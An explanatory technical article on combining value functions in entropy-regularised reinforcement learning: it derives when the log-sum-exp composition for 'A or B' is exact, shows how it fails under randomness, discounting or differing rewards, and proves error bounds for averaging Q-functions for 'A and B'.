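# Composing value functions in entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, and the error bounds on the result

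## What does it mean to compose value functions, and what does the entropy term change?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Many methods learn a value function, a table or neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Composing value functions means combining those from several tasks the agent has already solved, with a simple formula such as an average or a maximum, and using the result to choose actions in a new task without any new experience of it. For example, a robot arm that has learned separately to stack blocks and to avoid an obstacle could combine the two value functions to do both at once.

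Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, composed value functions on a real robot arm because the number of possible task combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Ten tasks have 1,023 non-empty subsets. Their robot took about two hours to learn block stacking, so at that rate training every subset separately would take about twelve weeks of continuous running, compared with twenty hours for the ten tasks alone. If "or" and "not" are allowed as well as "and", the growth is super-exponential, as Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) note in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*. Two base tasks give up to 16 distinct logical combinations, three give up to 256 and four give up to 65,536.

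Applying a formula to the value functions of old tasks does not, in general, yield the value function of the new task. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which penalises the agent for deviating from a fixed default behaviour, the error is zero for some combinations and has a computable bound for others.

### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities p(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action in each state.

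The agent aims to maximise the expected return, where the return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards along its path. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is weighted at about 35% of an immediate one. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. Some problems end when the agent reaches an absorbing state, such as a goal, and much of the work on composition studies these problems without discounting (γ = 1).

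The optimal Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

The expectation E is over the possible next states. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An agent with the optimal Q-function does not need to plan, because it can take the action with the highest value in each state.

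### The soft version

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning changes what the agent maximises. In the form that Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, use, the new objective is

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) − τ KL(π‖π0)(s_t) ) ]

Here π0 is a fixed reference policy, often the uniform one. KL(π‖π0) = Σ_a π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree in a state and grows as π puts more probability on actions that π0 rarely takes. The temperature τ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The same objective is used to fine-tune language models on human feedback, where π0 is the model before fine-tuning. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as standard in nearly all such work.

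The best policy under this objective has a closed form, and the derivation of Schulman and colleagues takes only a few lines. Consider a single decision with action values Q(a). Define

V = τ log Σ_a π0(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

π_B(a) = π0(a) exp((Q(a) − V)/τ)

The probabilities π_B(a) sum to one because of the way V is defined. Solving the second line for Q(a) gives Q(a) = V + τ log(π_B(a)/π0(a)). Putting that into the quantity the agent maximises, the average of Q(a) under π minus τ KL(π‖π0), leaves

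V − τ KL(π‖π_B)

Only the second term depends on π, and its minimum is zero, reached when π = π_B. The Boltzmann policy π_B is therefore optimal and achieves the value V. Using any other policy π at that decision lowers the value by exactly τ KL(π‖π_B).

With many steps the same calculation applies at every state, and V, the soft value, takes the place of the maximum in the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = τ log Σ_a π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

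This is the soft Bellman equation. Its solution, the soft Q-function, includes the KL penalty for every later decision but not for the current one. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the solution.

The soft value is a smooth approximation to the largest Q-value. It never exceeds that maximum, and with n equally likely reference actions it is at most τ log n below it. As τ goes to zero, this gap vanishes and the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) shows that the soft Q-function increases monotonically to the ordinary one as τ falls, because the KL penalty can only lower the value.

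For any positive τ, the agent keeps some randomness, even where one action is plainly worse. Van Niekerk and colleagues give a two-state example in which "right" ends the episode, "left" returns the agent to where it was, and each action has a reward of −1. With a uniform π0, τ = 1 and no discounting, always going right has a value of −1 − log 2 = −1.693. The Boltzmann policy goes left 18% of the time, wasting a step each time, but has a higher value of −1.490 because its smaller KL penalty more than makes up for the wasted steps.

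Several papers, including both Haarnoja papers, add an entropy bonus to the reward, whereas Schulman and colleagues subtract a KL penalty. With a uniform π0 over n actions, the two differ by a constant τ log n per step. This constant doesn't change the optimal policy when all episodes have the same length. If the agent can choose when to stop, the entropy bonus gives it a small extra reward for each step it continues.

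### A fork with two actions

The smallest useful example has one state and two actions, left and right, both of which end the episode. Task A gives a reward of 2 for left and 0 for right. Task B gives 0 for left and 2 for right. The reference policy is uniform and τ = 1.

Nothing follows the choice, so the soft Q-values are just the rewards: Q_A(left) = 2 and Q_A(right) = 0. The soft value of the state is

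V_A = log((e² + 1)/2) = 1.434

and V_B is the same by symmetry. In task A the Boltzmann policy goes left with probability ½ exp(2 − 1.434) = 0.881. Its average reward is 1.762, its KL charge is 0.328, and the difference is 1.434, as it should be. Always going left would earn 2 − log 2 = 1.307, and tossing a coin would earn 1.

These numbers depend strongly on the temperature. At τ = 0.1 the value of the fork is 1.931 and the agent almost always goes left. At τ = 10 the value is 1.050 and it goes left 55% of the time. Under the entropy-bonus convention, the value at τ = 1 would be log(e² + 1) = 2.127, which is higher than any available reward.

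### Combining rewards

"Composition" refers to two different operations. The first combines the rewards of existing tasks to define a new task. Because it is a definition, it can suit its purpose well or badly but can't be wrong. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) starts with base tasks whose optimal Q-functions are known, and defines a composite task as one with the same states, actions, dynamics and discount, whose reward is some function of the base rewards.

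The usual choices appear below, with their results for two outcomes. Outcome X gives a reward of 5 under task A and 0 under task B. Outcome Y gives a reward of 2 under both. The temperature is 1, the weights are equal, and rewards range from 0 to 5.

| Composite task | Reward | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B (maximum) | max(r_A, r_B) | 5 | 2 |
| A or B (weighted log-sum-exp) | τ log(w_A exp(r_A/τ) + w_B exp(r_B/τ)) | 4.31 | 2 |
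| A and B (average) | (r_A + r_B)/2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| A and B (minimum) | min(r_A, r_B) | 0 | 2 |
| not A | r_max + r_min − r_A | 0 | 3 |

The log-sum-exp, with non-negative weights that sum to one, is the soft value formula applied across tasks instead of actions. It approaches the plain maximum as τ approaches zero, for any positive weights. On the fork, this form of "A or B" gives either action a value of log((e² + 1)/2) = 1.434, the same as V_A, because both calculations combine a 2 and a 0 with equal weight.

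The two rows for "and" rank the outcomes differently. X has the higher average, because a large success on A makes up for complete failure on B, while Y has the higher minimum. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define "and" as the minimum and object to the average for this reason. If A is "reach the left side" and B is "reach the bottom", averaging rewards the agent for stopping at the top left, which satisfies only A. The objection is strongest for all-or-nothing goals. With graded rewards, such as minus the distance to a target line, the average does peak where the two lines cross, and Haarnoja and colleagues chose it for robotics with such objectives in mind. Their paper switches between "adding" and "averaging", but the two differ at a fixed temperature, because a sum of K rewards at temperature τ poses the same problem as their average at temperature τ/K.

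Negation also has two versions. Adamczyk and colleagues flip the sign of the reward, to −r. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use the formula in the table, where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards that any task in the family gives for that state and action. In their test maze, each step has a reward of −0.1 and reaching a goal has a reward of 2. All tasks share the step reward, so their negation leaves it at −0.1. Flipping the sign would change it to +0.1, and the agent would benefit from wandering forever.

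### Combining Q-functions

The second operation acts on solutions. It averages the base Q-functions, or takes their maximum or minimum, and uses the result, called the composed Q-function, as a guess at the optimal Q-function of the composite task. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of several possible starting estimates, alongside Q-values from easier tasks and the agent's own partly trained Q-values.

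The guess is always right for single-step problems, because Q and r are then equal. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point for averages and adds that the guess fails for longer horizons.

Averaging Q-functions would also be correct if the policy never changed. For a fixed policy, the Q-function of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of the separate Q-functions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves this using only the linearity of expectations. The result still holds with the KL penalty if the weights sum to one, because every component then carries the same penalty. But the Q-functions an agent brings from its base tasks do not share a policy. Q_A is the value of an action if the agent then pursues A, and Q_B is its value if the agent then pursues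 B, so averaging them credits the action with both futures.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example without regularisation. An agent can stay put, collect prize 1 or collect prize 2, and collecting either prize ends the episode. Suppose each prize is worth 1 in its own task and 0 in the other, with γ = 0.9. In each base task, staying put is worth 0.9, since the agent can take its prize on the next step. The averaged Q-function is therefore 0.9 for staying and 0.5 for collecting either prize. These values are the same at every step, so the agent always stays and never collects a prize. In the task with averaged rewards, the true value of staying is 0.45. Laroche and colleagues trace the error to the Bellman equation, which for the composite task uses the maximum of a sum, whereas combining the Q-functions gives a sum of maxima, which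 is never smaller.

A soft maximum does not remove the problem. If a forced move with no reward of its own comes before the fork, both base tasks value that move at γ × 1.434. That value comes from going left 88% of the time in task A and right 88% of the time in task B, and no single policy does both. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) calls the averaged Q-function "optimistic" for this reason.

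Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoid the clash by having each component learn the value of the policy the whole agent is actually following. They found that summing these values leads to globally optimal behaviour, whereas components that each learn their own optimum lead to suboptimal behaviour. But the summed values apply to only one combination. A new combination has a new policy and requires new learning, which composition was supposed to avoid.

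Composition can also fail when tasks have several acceptable goals. Suppose task A can be completed at a nearby door on the left or a distant door on the right, and task B at a nearby door straight ahead or the same distant door. "A and B" can then be completed only at the distant door. Near the start, however, the optimal Q-function for A reflects the route to the left-hand door and the one for B reflects the route straight ahead. Neither contains the value of heading for the distant door, so a cleverer formula for combining them would not help. Nangue Tasse and colleagues conclude that ordinary value functions cannot support this kind of "and" in general, and they have the agent learn a separate value for every goal. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) start from the same observation in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*.

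The entropy term makes value functions easier to combine. Dividing V by τ and taking exponentials turns the soft value into a weighted sum, exp(V/τ) = Σ_a π0(a) exp(Q(a)/τ), and sums are much easier to combine than maxima. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, use this to prove that "A or B" composition can be exact under deterministic dynamics. For averages, Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) get a bound that depends on how much the base policies differ. They note that they could offer no guarantee without the entropy term.

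### Three different errors

Calling a composed Q-function "close" can mean at least three things. Here, Q_opt is the optimal Q-function of the composite task, Q_comp is the composed Q-function, and π_comp is the composed policy (the Boltzmann policy of Q_comp).

The value gap, Q_comp(s,a) − Q_opt(s,a), is the error in the composed Q-values. The regret is how much less reward π_comp collects on the composite task than the optimal policy does, so it cannot be negative. The estimation error is the difference between the agent's learned base Q-functions and the true ones. In the example with two prizes, the estimation error is zero, the value gap is 0.45 for staying and zero for taking either prize, and the regret is 0.5, which is all the reward available.

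The value gap and the regret can differ greatly. Adding 100 to every entry of Q_comp raises the value gap by 100 but leaves the regret unchanged, because the Boltzmann policy depends only on differences between the actions' values. A modest value gap can also cause a small loss at every step, and over a long effective horizon these losses can add up to a regret many times the size of the gap. Whether estimation errors cancel depends on the composition formula. If the learned Q_A is too high by 0.3 everywhere and the learned Q_B is too low by 0.3, the errors cancel in the average, but the maximum is too high wherever A has the larger value.

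The value gap of the average and the regret need separate theorems. Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) prove one for each, but both assume exact base Q-functions, which a trained neural network cannot be relied on to provide. Adamczyk and colleagues (2023) also prove separate results for a wider class of compositions, and they extend the bounds on the value function to base Q-functions known only to within some ε.

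## When is the combination for "A or B" exact?

Van Niekerk and colleagues (2019) identified a class of tasks for which an agent can calculate the optimal Q-function of "A or B" exactly from the optimal Q-functions of A and B. The calculation applies the weighted log-sum-exp to the rewards to define the new task, and to the Q-functions to solve it.

### The theorem

The theorem covers any number of base tasks with the same states, the same finite set of actions, the same temperature τ and the same reference policy π0. It also needs four conditions:

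- The dynamics are deterministic, so each action in each state leads to exactly one next state.
- The return is the plain sum of rewards, without discounting (γ = 1).
- All the tasks share one set of absorbing states.
- The tasks' rewards differ only in the absorbing states. Everywhere else, all tasks give the same reward r(s,a), for example −0.1 per step.

In an absorbing state, the agent takes one last action, collects its reward, and the episode ends. Because an undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite, van Niekerk and colleagues also assume that at least one policy is sure to finish, and that any policy that might never finish has a value that is unbounded below. A negative reward on every step is enough to satisfy the second assumption.

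Now choose non-negative weights w_k that sum to one, and define a new task whose reward in the absorbing states is

r(s,a) = τ log Σ_k w_k exp(r_k(s,a)/τ)

The theorem states that the optimal soft Q-function of this task, in every state and for every action, is

Q(s,a) = τ log Σ_k w_k exp(Q_k(s,a)/τ)

The value gap is therefore zero, and so is the regret.

### The proof

The proof works with exponentiated Q-functions. Let Z_k(s,a) = exp(Q_k(s,a)/τ) for base task k, and let s′ be the state that follows action a in state s. Without discounting or randomness, the soft Bellman equation outside the absorbing states is Q_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_k(s′). Dividing by τ and exponentiating both sides gives

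Z_k(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/τ) Σ_a′ π0(a′|s′) Z_k(s′,a′)

The exponential cancels the logarithm in the soft value, so the equation is now linear in Z_k. If we multiply it by w_k and sum over the tasks, the factor exp(r(s,a)/τ) comes out of the sum because it is the same for every task. Z = Σ_k w_k Z_k therefore satisfies the same equation.

In an absorbing state nothing follows the last action, so Z_k(s,a) = exp(r_k(s,a)/τ). The weighted sum of these terms is exp(r(s,a)/τ), because the new task defines its reward that way. So τ log Z satisfies the new task's soft Bellman equation everywhere. Van Niekerk and colleagues show that this equation has only one bounded solution, which must be the optimal Q-function.

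### The fork with unequal prizes

Take the fork from the previous section, again at τ = 1, but raise B's prize for going right from 2 to 3 and give the two tasks equal weights. Both actions end the episode, so the fork is itself an absorbing state. The exponentiated rewards are:

| | Left | Right | Average over actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 7.389 | 1 | 4.195 |
| Task B | 1 | 20.086 | 10.543 |
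| Average over tasks | 4.195 | 10.543 | 7.369 |

The logarithms of the right-hand column are V_A = 1.434 and V_B = 2.355, and the composition formula averages that column. Solving the new task directly averages over tasks first, which gives the rewards in the bottom row, and then over actions. Both methods give 7.369, whose logarithm is 1.997, because the four numbers can be added in any order.

To test the formula beyond a single decision, suppose a forced move with a reward of −0.1 comes before the fork. The base values of that move are 1.334 and 2.255, and the formula gives 1.897, which is exactly 0.1 less than the value of the fork. Each further step with a shared reward works the same way.

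The composed policy also has a simple form. Substituting the composed Q-function into the Boltzmann policy gives

π(a|s) = Σ_k m_k(s) π_k(a|s), where m_k(s) = w_k exp(V_k(s)/τ) / Σ_j w_j exp(V_j(s)/τ)

In each state, the agent in effect draws one base task at random and follows that task's policy for one step. At the fork, it follows A's policy with probability 0.285 and B's with probability 0.715, and overall it goes right 71.5% of the time. As the agent approaches A's goal, V_A rises relative to V_B and the draw increasingly favours A, so the agent usually settles on one goal instead of switching between them.

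### Todorov's earlier result

The idea comes from control theory. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) proved the same kind of theorem, including the mixture formula for the policy, for "linearly solvable" control problems. In these problems, the agent directly chooses the next-state probabilities u(s′|s) instead of choosing actions. This has a cost of KL(u‖p), where the passive dynamics p(s′|s) describe how the system moves if left alone. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates this with a coin that is fair if left alone, where heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The optimal choice is to bias the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time. Ruling out heads altogether would add more KL cost than it saves.

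Writing z(s) = exp(V(s)/τ), the Bellman equation for such a problem becomes

z(s) = exp(r(s)/τ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s) z(s′)

which is linear, so weighted sums of solutions are again solutions. The resemblance to the proof above is close. In a deterministic environment where each action leads to a different state, choosing probabilities for actions is the same as choosing probabilities for next states, and π0 plays the part of the passive dynamics. Van Niekerk and colleagues keep ordinary actions, and their rewards may depend on them.

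The practical difference is what the agent must know beforehand. Todorov's method needs the passive dynamics as a table with a row and a column for every state, which van Niekerk and colleagues think limits it to low-dimensional problems. In Todorov's own model of a two-jointed arm, two joint angles, their velocities and a short timer came to about 20 million states. The table was still manageable because each row had only about 50 non-zero entries, and the solver took under two minutes. Todorov then mixed the controllers for reaching two targets. The resulting controller took the hand to one target or the other depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand on the way.

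### Which tasks the formula can reach

Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, give a new proof that helps explain why the log-sum-exp appears. They start from the fact that the difference between the optimal Q-function and any guess is the optimal soft Q-function of another problem, whose reward is the guess's Bellman residual, r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s,a). If the residual is zero everywhere, the guess is exact, so they look for a formula that makes it zero. In an absorbing state Q equals r, so the formula for Q-functions must be the same as the formula for rewards. Elsewhere the soft Bellman equation must preserve the formula, and it does preserve a weighted sum of exponentials. The argument shows that the log-sum-exp works but does not rule out other formulas.

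Their version also drops the requirement that the weights sum to one, which Todorov's theorem had not imposed either. This makes little difference, because multiplying all the weights by a constant c doesn't change the agent's behaviour. It adds τ log c to every terminal reward and, since every episode ends exactly once, to every value.

Still, allowing weights that don't sum to one makes it easier to match a particular reward. At τ = 1, equal weights turn the fork's prizes of 2 and 3 into 1.434 and 2.355. Weights of 0.871 and 0.957 give exactly 2 and 3, the plain maximum of the base rewards. The composed value of the fork is then 2.620, which is correct for that task. Scaling those weights to sum to one gives 0.476 and 0.524, which produce prizes of 1.397 and 2.397 and the same policy.

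In general, the combination is exact only if the exponentiated terminal rewards of the new task are a weighted sum of those of the base tasks. A library with one base task for each of six objects is enough for all 63 non-empty "or" combinations. Arbitrary terminal rewards need as many independent base tasks as there are terminal outcomes, so the library can become large. Todorov tested how well a smaller library would work, using a disk-shaped region with 24,520 interior states, 4,163 boundary states and 200 tasks that differed in where the agent should leave the disk. A standard matrix approximation reduced the library to 70 or 40 components. These reproduced exp(V/τ) well but V less well, because the logarithm magnifies small errors wherever exp(V/τ) is close to zero. Some of the approximations of exp(V/τ) were negative near the boundary, which left V undefined there.

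### As the temperature falls to zero

Like the composite reward, the composed Q-function approaches a plain maximum as τ falls, because a positive weight w_k contributes only τ log w_k:

Q(s,a) = max_k Q_k(s,a)

The value of the fork shows how quickly the weights lose their influence:

| Temperature | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 on A, 0.1 on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.997 | 1.575 |
| 0.1 | 2.861 | 2.700 |
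| 0.01 | 2.986 | 2.970 |
| Limit at 0 | 3 | 3 |

Van Niekerk and colleagues derive the maximum rule as this limit, so it also holds in ordinary reinforcement learning. The rule also follows directly from the Bellman equation. At zero temperature, each base task's value function satisfies Q_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + max over a′ of Q_k(s′,a′). If we take the maximum over tasks on both sides, we can swap the maxima over tasks and actions on the right, so the maximum of the Q_k satisfies the same equation.

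Van Niekerk and colleagues describe a trade-off in using the zero-temperature limit. To favour A over B to a chosen degree, an agent needs a positive temperature, which makes its behaviour somewhat random. At zero temperature, the only way to favour A is to change the base rewards, which means learning a new Q-function.

### If the dynamics are random

Many games and puzzles have deterministic dynamics, and so does text generation by a language model, where the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. In robotics and markets, transitions are random, so the soft Bellman equation contains the average of V(s′) over the possible next states. Taking the exponential of that average does not give the average of the exponentials, so the equation for Z is no longer linear.

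The equation Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + τ log E[exp(V(s′)/τ)] stays linear, but it describes a different agent. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that such an agent is risk-seeking and may take extremely dangerous actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward. For example, at τ = 1 the equation values a 10% chance of 10 (and otherwise nothing) at 7.70, although the average is 1, so the agent would prefer the gamble to a certain 5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this optimism to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics. In Todorov's problems the agent can influence them, for a penalty, which is why his theorem allows random passive dynamics. Todorov notes, however, that the theory therefore cannot model disturbances that the agent's own controls could not have produced.

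Van Niekerk and colleagues use a small counterexample to show that their condition is necessary. From a start state, three actions lead at random to a red, a purple or a blue goal. Task A gives a reward of 1 for reaching purple, task B gives a reward of 1 for reaching blue, and all other rewards are 0.

| Action | Red | Purple | Blue | Q_A | Q_B | Maximum | True value for "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
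| a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Action c always reaches one of the two goals, so it earns 1, but the maximum rule picks a or b and earns 0.9. Action c has a probability of 1/2 of succeeding at each task. Neither Q-function represents the fact that c succeeds at one task exactly when it fails at the other.

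The formula still fails at a positive temperature. At τ = 1 with equal weights, it gives 0.510 for a and b, whose true value is 0.558, and 0.500 for c, whose true value is 0.620. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni list the extension to stochastic dynamics as an open question. Given this example, any such extension would need a different formula or extra conditions on the randomness.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that a better formula may not be enough if the library is small. Their example has one action for every non-empty set of goals. Each action leads to a random goal in its set and incurs a small penalty, which shrinks as the set grows. The best action for a task is therefore the one whose set exactly matches the goals the task accepts. With 16 goals, there are 65,535 such sets, each with its own best action. They conclude that no method that takes a maximum or weighted average over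 a few Q-functions can be optimal in all of these tasks.

This is a worst case, and their own experiment was much milder. They placed 16 goals in a grid of rooms and made the agent's moves slip in a wrong direction with a probability between 0 and 0.5. At each slip probability, they retrained the value functions, which had a separate value for every goal, and composed them. The composed policies stayed close to optimal when slips were rare and fell further behind as slips became common. The decline may have been gentle partly because the action for collecting a goal never slipped. A slip therefore delayed the agent by a few steps, whereas in the counterexample one random draw decides the whole episode.

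### If rewards are discounted

With a discount, the exponentiated equation becomes

Z_k(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/τ) ( Σ_a′ π0(a′|s′) Z_k(s′,a′) )^γ

and the power γ destroys the linearity. Todorov found the same pattern in linearly solvable problems: the equation is linear for finite-horizon, total and average costs, but not for discounted ones.

The error can be small. With γ = 0.9, the forced move before the fork has a true value of 1.698, and the formula gives 1.689. When the weights sum to one, the formula never overestimates the true value, because raising to a power between zero and one is a concave operation, so the average of the powers is never more than the power of the average.

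At zero temperature, the maximum rule remains exact with discounting. Multiplying the Q-values by the same γ does not change which one is largest, so the argument with two maxima still holds.

### If rewards differ before the end

The proof factors exp(r(s,a)/τ) out of the sum over tasks, which is valid only if all tasks give the same reward at (s,a). Suppose instead that a ten-step route gives a reward of 1 on odd steps under task A and 1 on even steps under task B, and that "A or B" gives the larger of the two rewards at every step. The route is worth 5 under each base task, so the maximum rule also assigns it 5. But under the composite task it gives 1 on every step, for a total of 10. If another route gives 6 under both tasks, all on its last step, the agent takes that route and gets 4 less than it could have.

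The maximum rule treats "A or B" as a choice of one task for the whole episode, while the composite reward lets the agent switch tasks at each step. The two agree when the tasks' rewards differ only at the end, because the agent then collects only one reward that depends on the task. The theorem therefore does not cover penalties along the way that apply to only one task, such as a penalty for bumping into an obstacle. For general rewards, the maximum is still a lower bound on the optimal Q-function. Adamczyk and colleagues prove this and several other one-sided bounds.

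### If the tasks end in different places

A corridor has a prize of 1 after one step and a prize of 3 after two, and each step gives a reward of −0.1. Task A is to collect the large prize, and task B is to collect the small one. If the small prize does not end an episode of task A, then moving forward is worth 2.8 in A. "A or B" ends at whichever prize the agent reaches first, so moving forward is worth 0.9 there, and the maximum rule is too high by 1.9. If the tasks shared an absorbing set, task A would also end at the small prize, with nothing collected. Moving forward would then be worth −0.1 in A and 0.9 in B, and the maximum would be correct.

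So base tasks intended for this kind of composition should all end at every goal, including the goals they do not reward.

### The video-game experiment

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested composition in a simple video game. The agent moves in four directions around a grid with fixed walls. Six objects, a square and a circle in each of blue, beige and purple, appear at random positions at the start of each episode. The agent receives a reward of −0.1 for every step and 1 for collecting a correct object, which ends the episode. It sees only an 84×84-pixel image. The researchers trained a separate neural network on each base task for 1.5 million steps, to get close to optimal performance.

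For "Purple or Blue", they took the maximum of the Purple and Blue networks' outputs, with no further training. In sample episodes, the agent took the shortest path to any purple or blue object. They also compared its returns over 50,000 episodes with those from using either base network alone. A network trained directly on "Purple or Blue" would have been a stricter comparison, since under the theorem the agent should behave optimally, not just better than with either base network.

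The game also departs from the theorem's assumption that the tasks share an absorbing set, since an episode of Purple ends only at a purple object and an episode of Blue only at a blue one. This does no harm here because all the prizes are equal. If the shortest route to a purple object passes through a blue one, the blue object is closer, so the maximum comes from the Blue network.

A second experiment, at τ = 1, varied the weights on two tasks, collecting the beige square and collecting the purple circle. Van Niekerk and colleagues present the weights as a way to give simultaneous objectives unequal importance. They moved the weight on the beige square from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, did 80 runs of 100 episodes at each setting, and counted how many of each object the agent collected.

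By the theorem, the weight on the beige square determines its reward in the composite task. If the wrong object ended the episode with a reward of 0, weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 would give the square rewards of 0.08, 0.62 and 0.97, respectively. How often the agent goes to the square depends on this reward and on how far away the square is.

The researchers also let episodes continue after the first object, with the agent acting on the maximum of the Blue, Beige and Purple networks. The agent collected all six objects. The theorem does not cover this use, because each base network's values account for only the next object. An agent that always heads for the nearest object can take a longer total route than one that plans the whole tour.

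Composition may have an advantage over direct training even when training time doesn't matter. Van Niekerk and colleagues observed informally that it is hard to train a network directly on a task with several acceptable goals. Its policy was extremely random when the temperature was too high, and when it was too low the policy quickly settled on one goal and stopped exploring the others. They found it far easier to train one network for each goal and combine them afterwards.

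## How wrong is the average of two Q-functions for "A and B"?

If "A and B" is defined by the averaged reward r = (r_A + r_B)/2, the composed Q-function is the average Q_comp = (Q_A + Q_B)/2. Haarnoja and colleagues proved bounds on its error in their 2018 robotics paper. The bounds hold with random dynamics, discounting, and rewards that differ at every step. The exact soft formula for "A or B" allows none of these.

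### The two bounds

The limits depend on how much the base policies π_A and π_B disagree. For a state s, define the disagreement term

d(s) = −log Σ_a √(π_A(a|s) π_B(a|s))

If the policies are identical, the sum is 1 and d is zero. As the policies put more of their probability on different actions, the sum shrinks towards zero and d grows without limit. d is half the Rényi divergence of order 1/2, one of a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions.

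The first result, a lemma, concerns the value gap. Written for any temperature, it is

Q_comp(s,a) ≥ Q_opt(s,a) ≥ Q_comp(s,a) − C\*(s,a)

C\*(s,a) = γ E[ τ d(s′) + max over a′ of C\*(s′,a′) ]

So the average never underestimates the optimal Q-function, and it overestimates by at most C\*. The second line is an ordinary Bellman equation with τd in place of the reward. C\* is therefore the return of an imaginary agent that seeks out the states where the two base policies differ most.

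The second result, a theorem, concerns the regret. Let Q_π be the return that the composed policy actually achieves on the composite task. Then

Q_π(s,a) ≥ Q_opt(s,a) − D\*(s,a)

D\*(s,a) = γ E[ C\*(s′,a′) + D\*(s′,a′) ], with a′ drawn from the composed policy

D\* adds up C\* along the path of the composed policy. C\* is already a sum over future steps, so D\* is a sum of sums, and Haarnoja and colleagues expect it to be quite loose.

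### Deriving them

Each base policy is a Boltzmann policy, so π_A = π0 exp((Q_A − V_A)/τ), and likewise for B. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives

√(π_A π_B) = π0 exp((Q_comp − (V_A + V_B)/2)/τ)

The composed policy is therefore the geometric mean of the base policies, rescaled to sum to one. An action needs a reasonable probability under both base policies to have a high probability under the composed one. Under the formula for "A or B", the composed policy is a weighted average, so a high probability under one base policy can be enough.

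Summing the equation over actions, taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

(V_A + V_B)/2 = V_comp + τ d

where V_comp is the soft value of Q_comp. Now average the soft Bellman equations of the two base tasks, and substitute this on the right:

Q_comp(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V_comp(s′) + τ d(s′) ]

Without the last term, this would be the soft Bellman equation of the composite task and the average would be exact, so the whole error comes from d. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the more the components overlap, the closer their sum is to the optimum.

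Haarnoja and colleagues prove the lemma by starting from Q_comp and repeatedly applying the composite task's soft Bellman equation, which converges to Q_opt. The first application subtracts γE[τd(s′)], which cannot raise the estimate because d is never negative. Lowering the equation's input never raises its output, so later applications cannot raise the estimate either. Therefore Q_comp ≥ Q_opt.

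For the lower bound, suppose that after k applications the estimate has fallen by at most C_k. The soft value of a state then falls by at most the largest C_k among its actions, so after the next application the estimate's total fall is at most γE[τd(s′) + max C_k(s′,a′)]. As k grows, this limit on the fall converges to C\*.

Using π_comp instead of π_opt for one decision loses τ KL(π_comp‖π_opt). Substituting the formulas for the two Boltzmann policies shows that this loss equals the average of Q_comp − Q_opt over the composed policy's actions, minus V_comp − V_opt. By the lemma, the average of Q_comp − Q_opt is at most the average of C\*, and V_comp − V_opt is not negative. Each decision therefore loses at most the average of C\*, and adding up these bounds gives D\*, which proves the theorem.

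### Optimal for the wrong reward

The equation for Q_comp supports a simpler reading. It is exactly the soft Bellman equation of a task with the reward

r(s,a) + γ E[ τ d(s′) ]

A soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so the averaged Q-function is the optimal Q-function of this other task. The task's reward is the averaged reward plus a bonus for entering states where the base policies disagree. The composed policy is optimal for that task, and it makes mistakes on "A and B" only where the bonus changes its choices.

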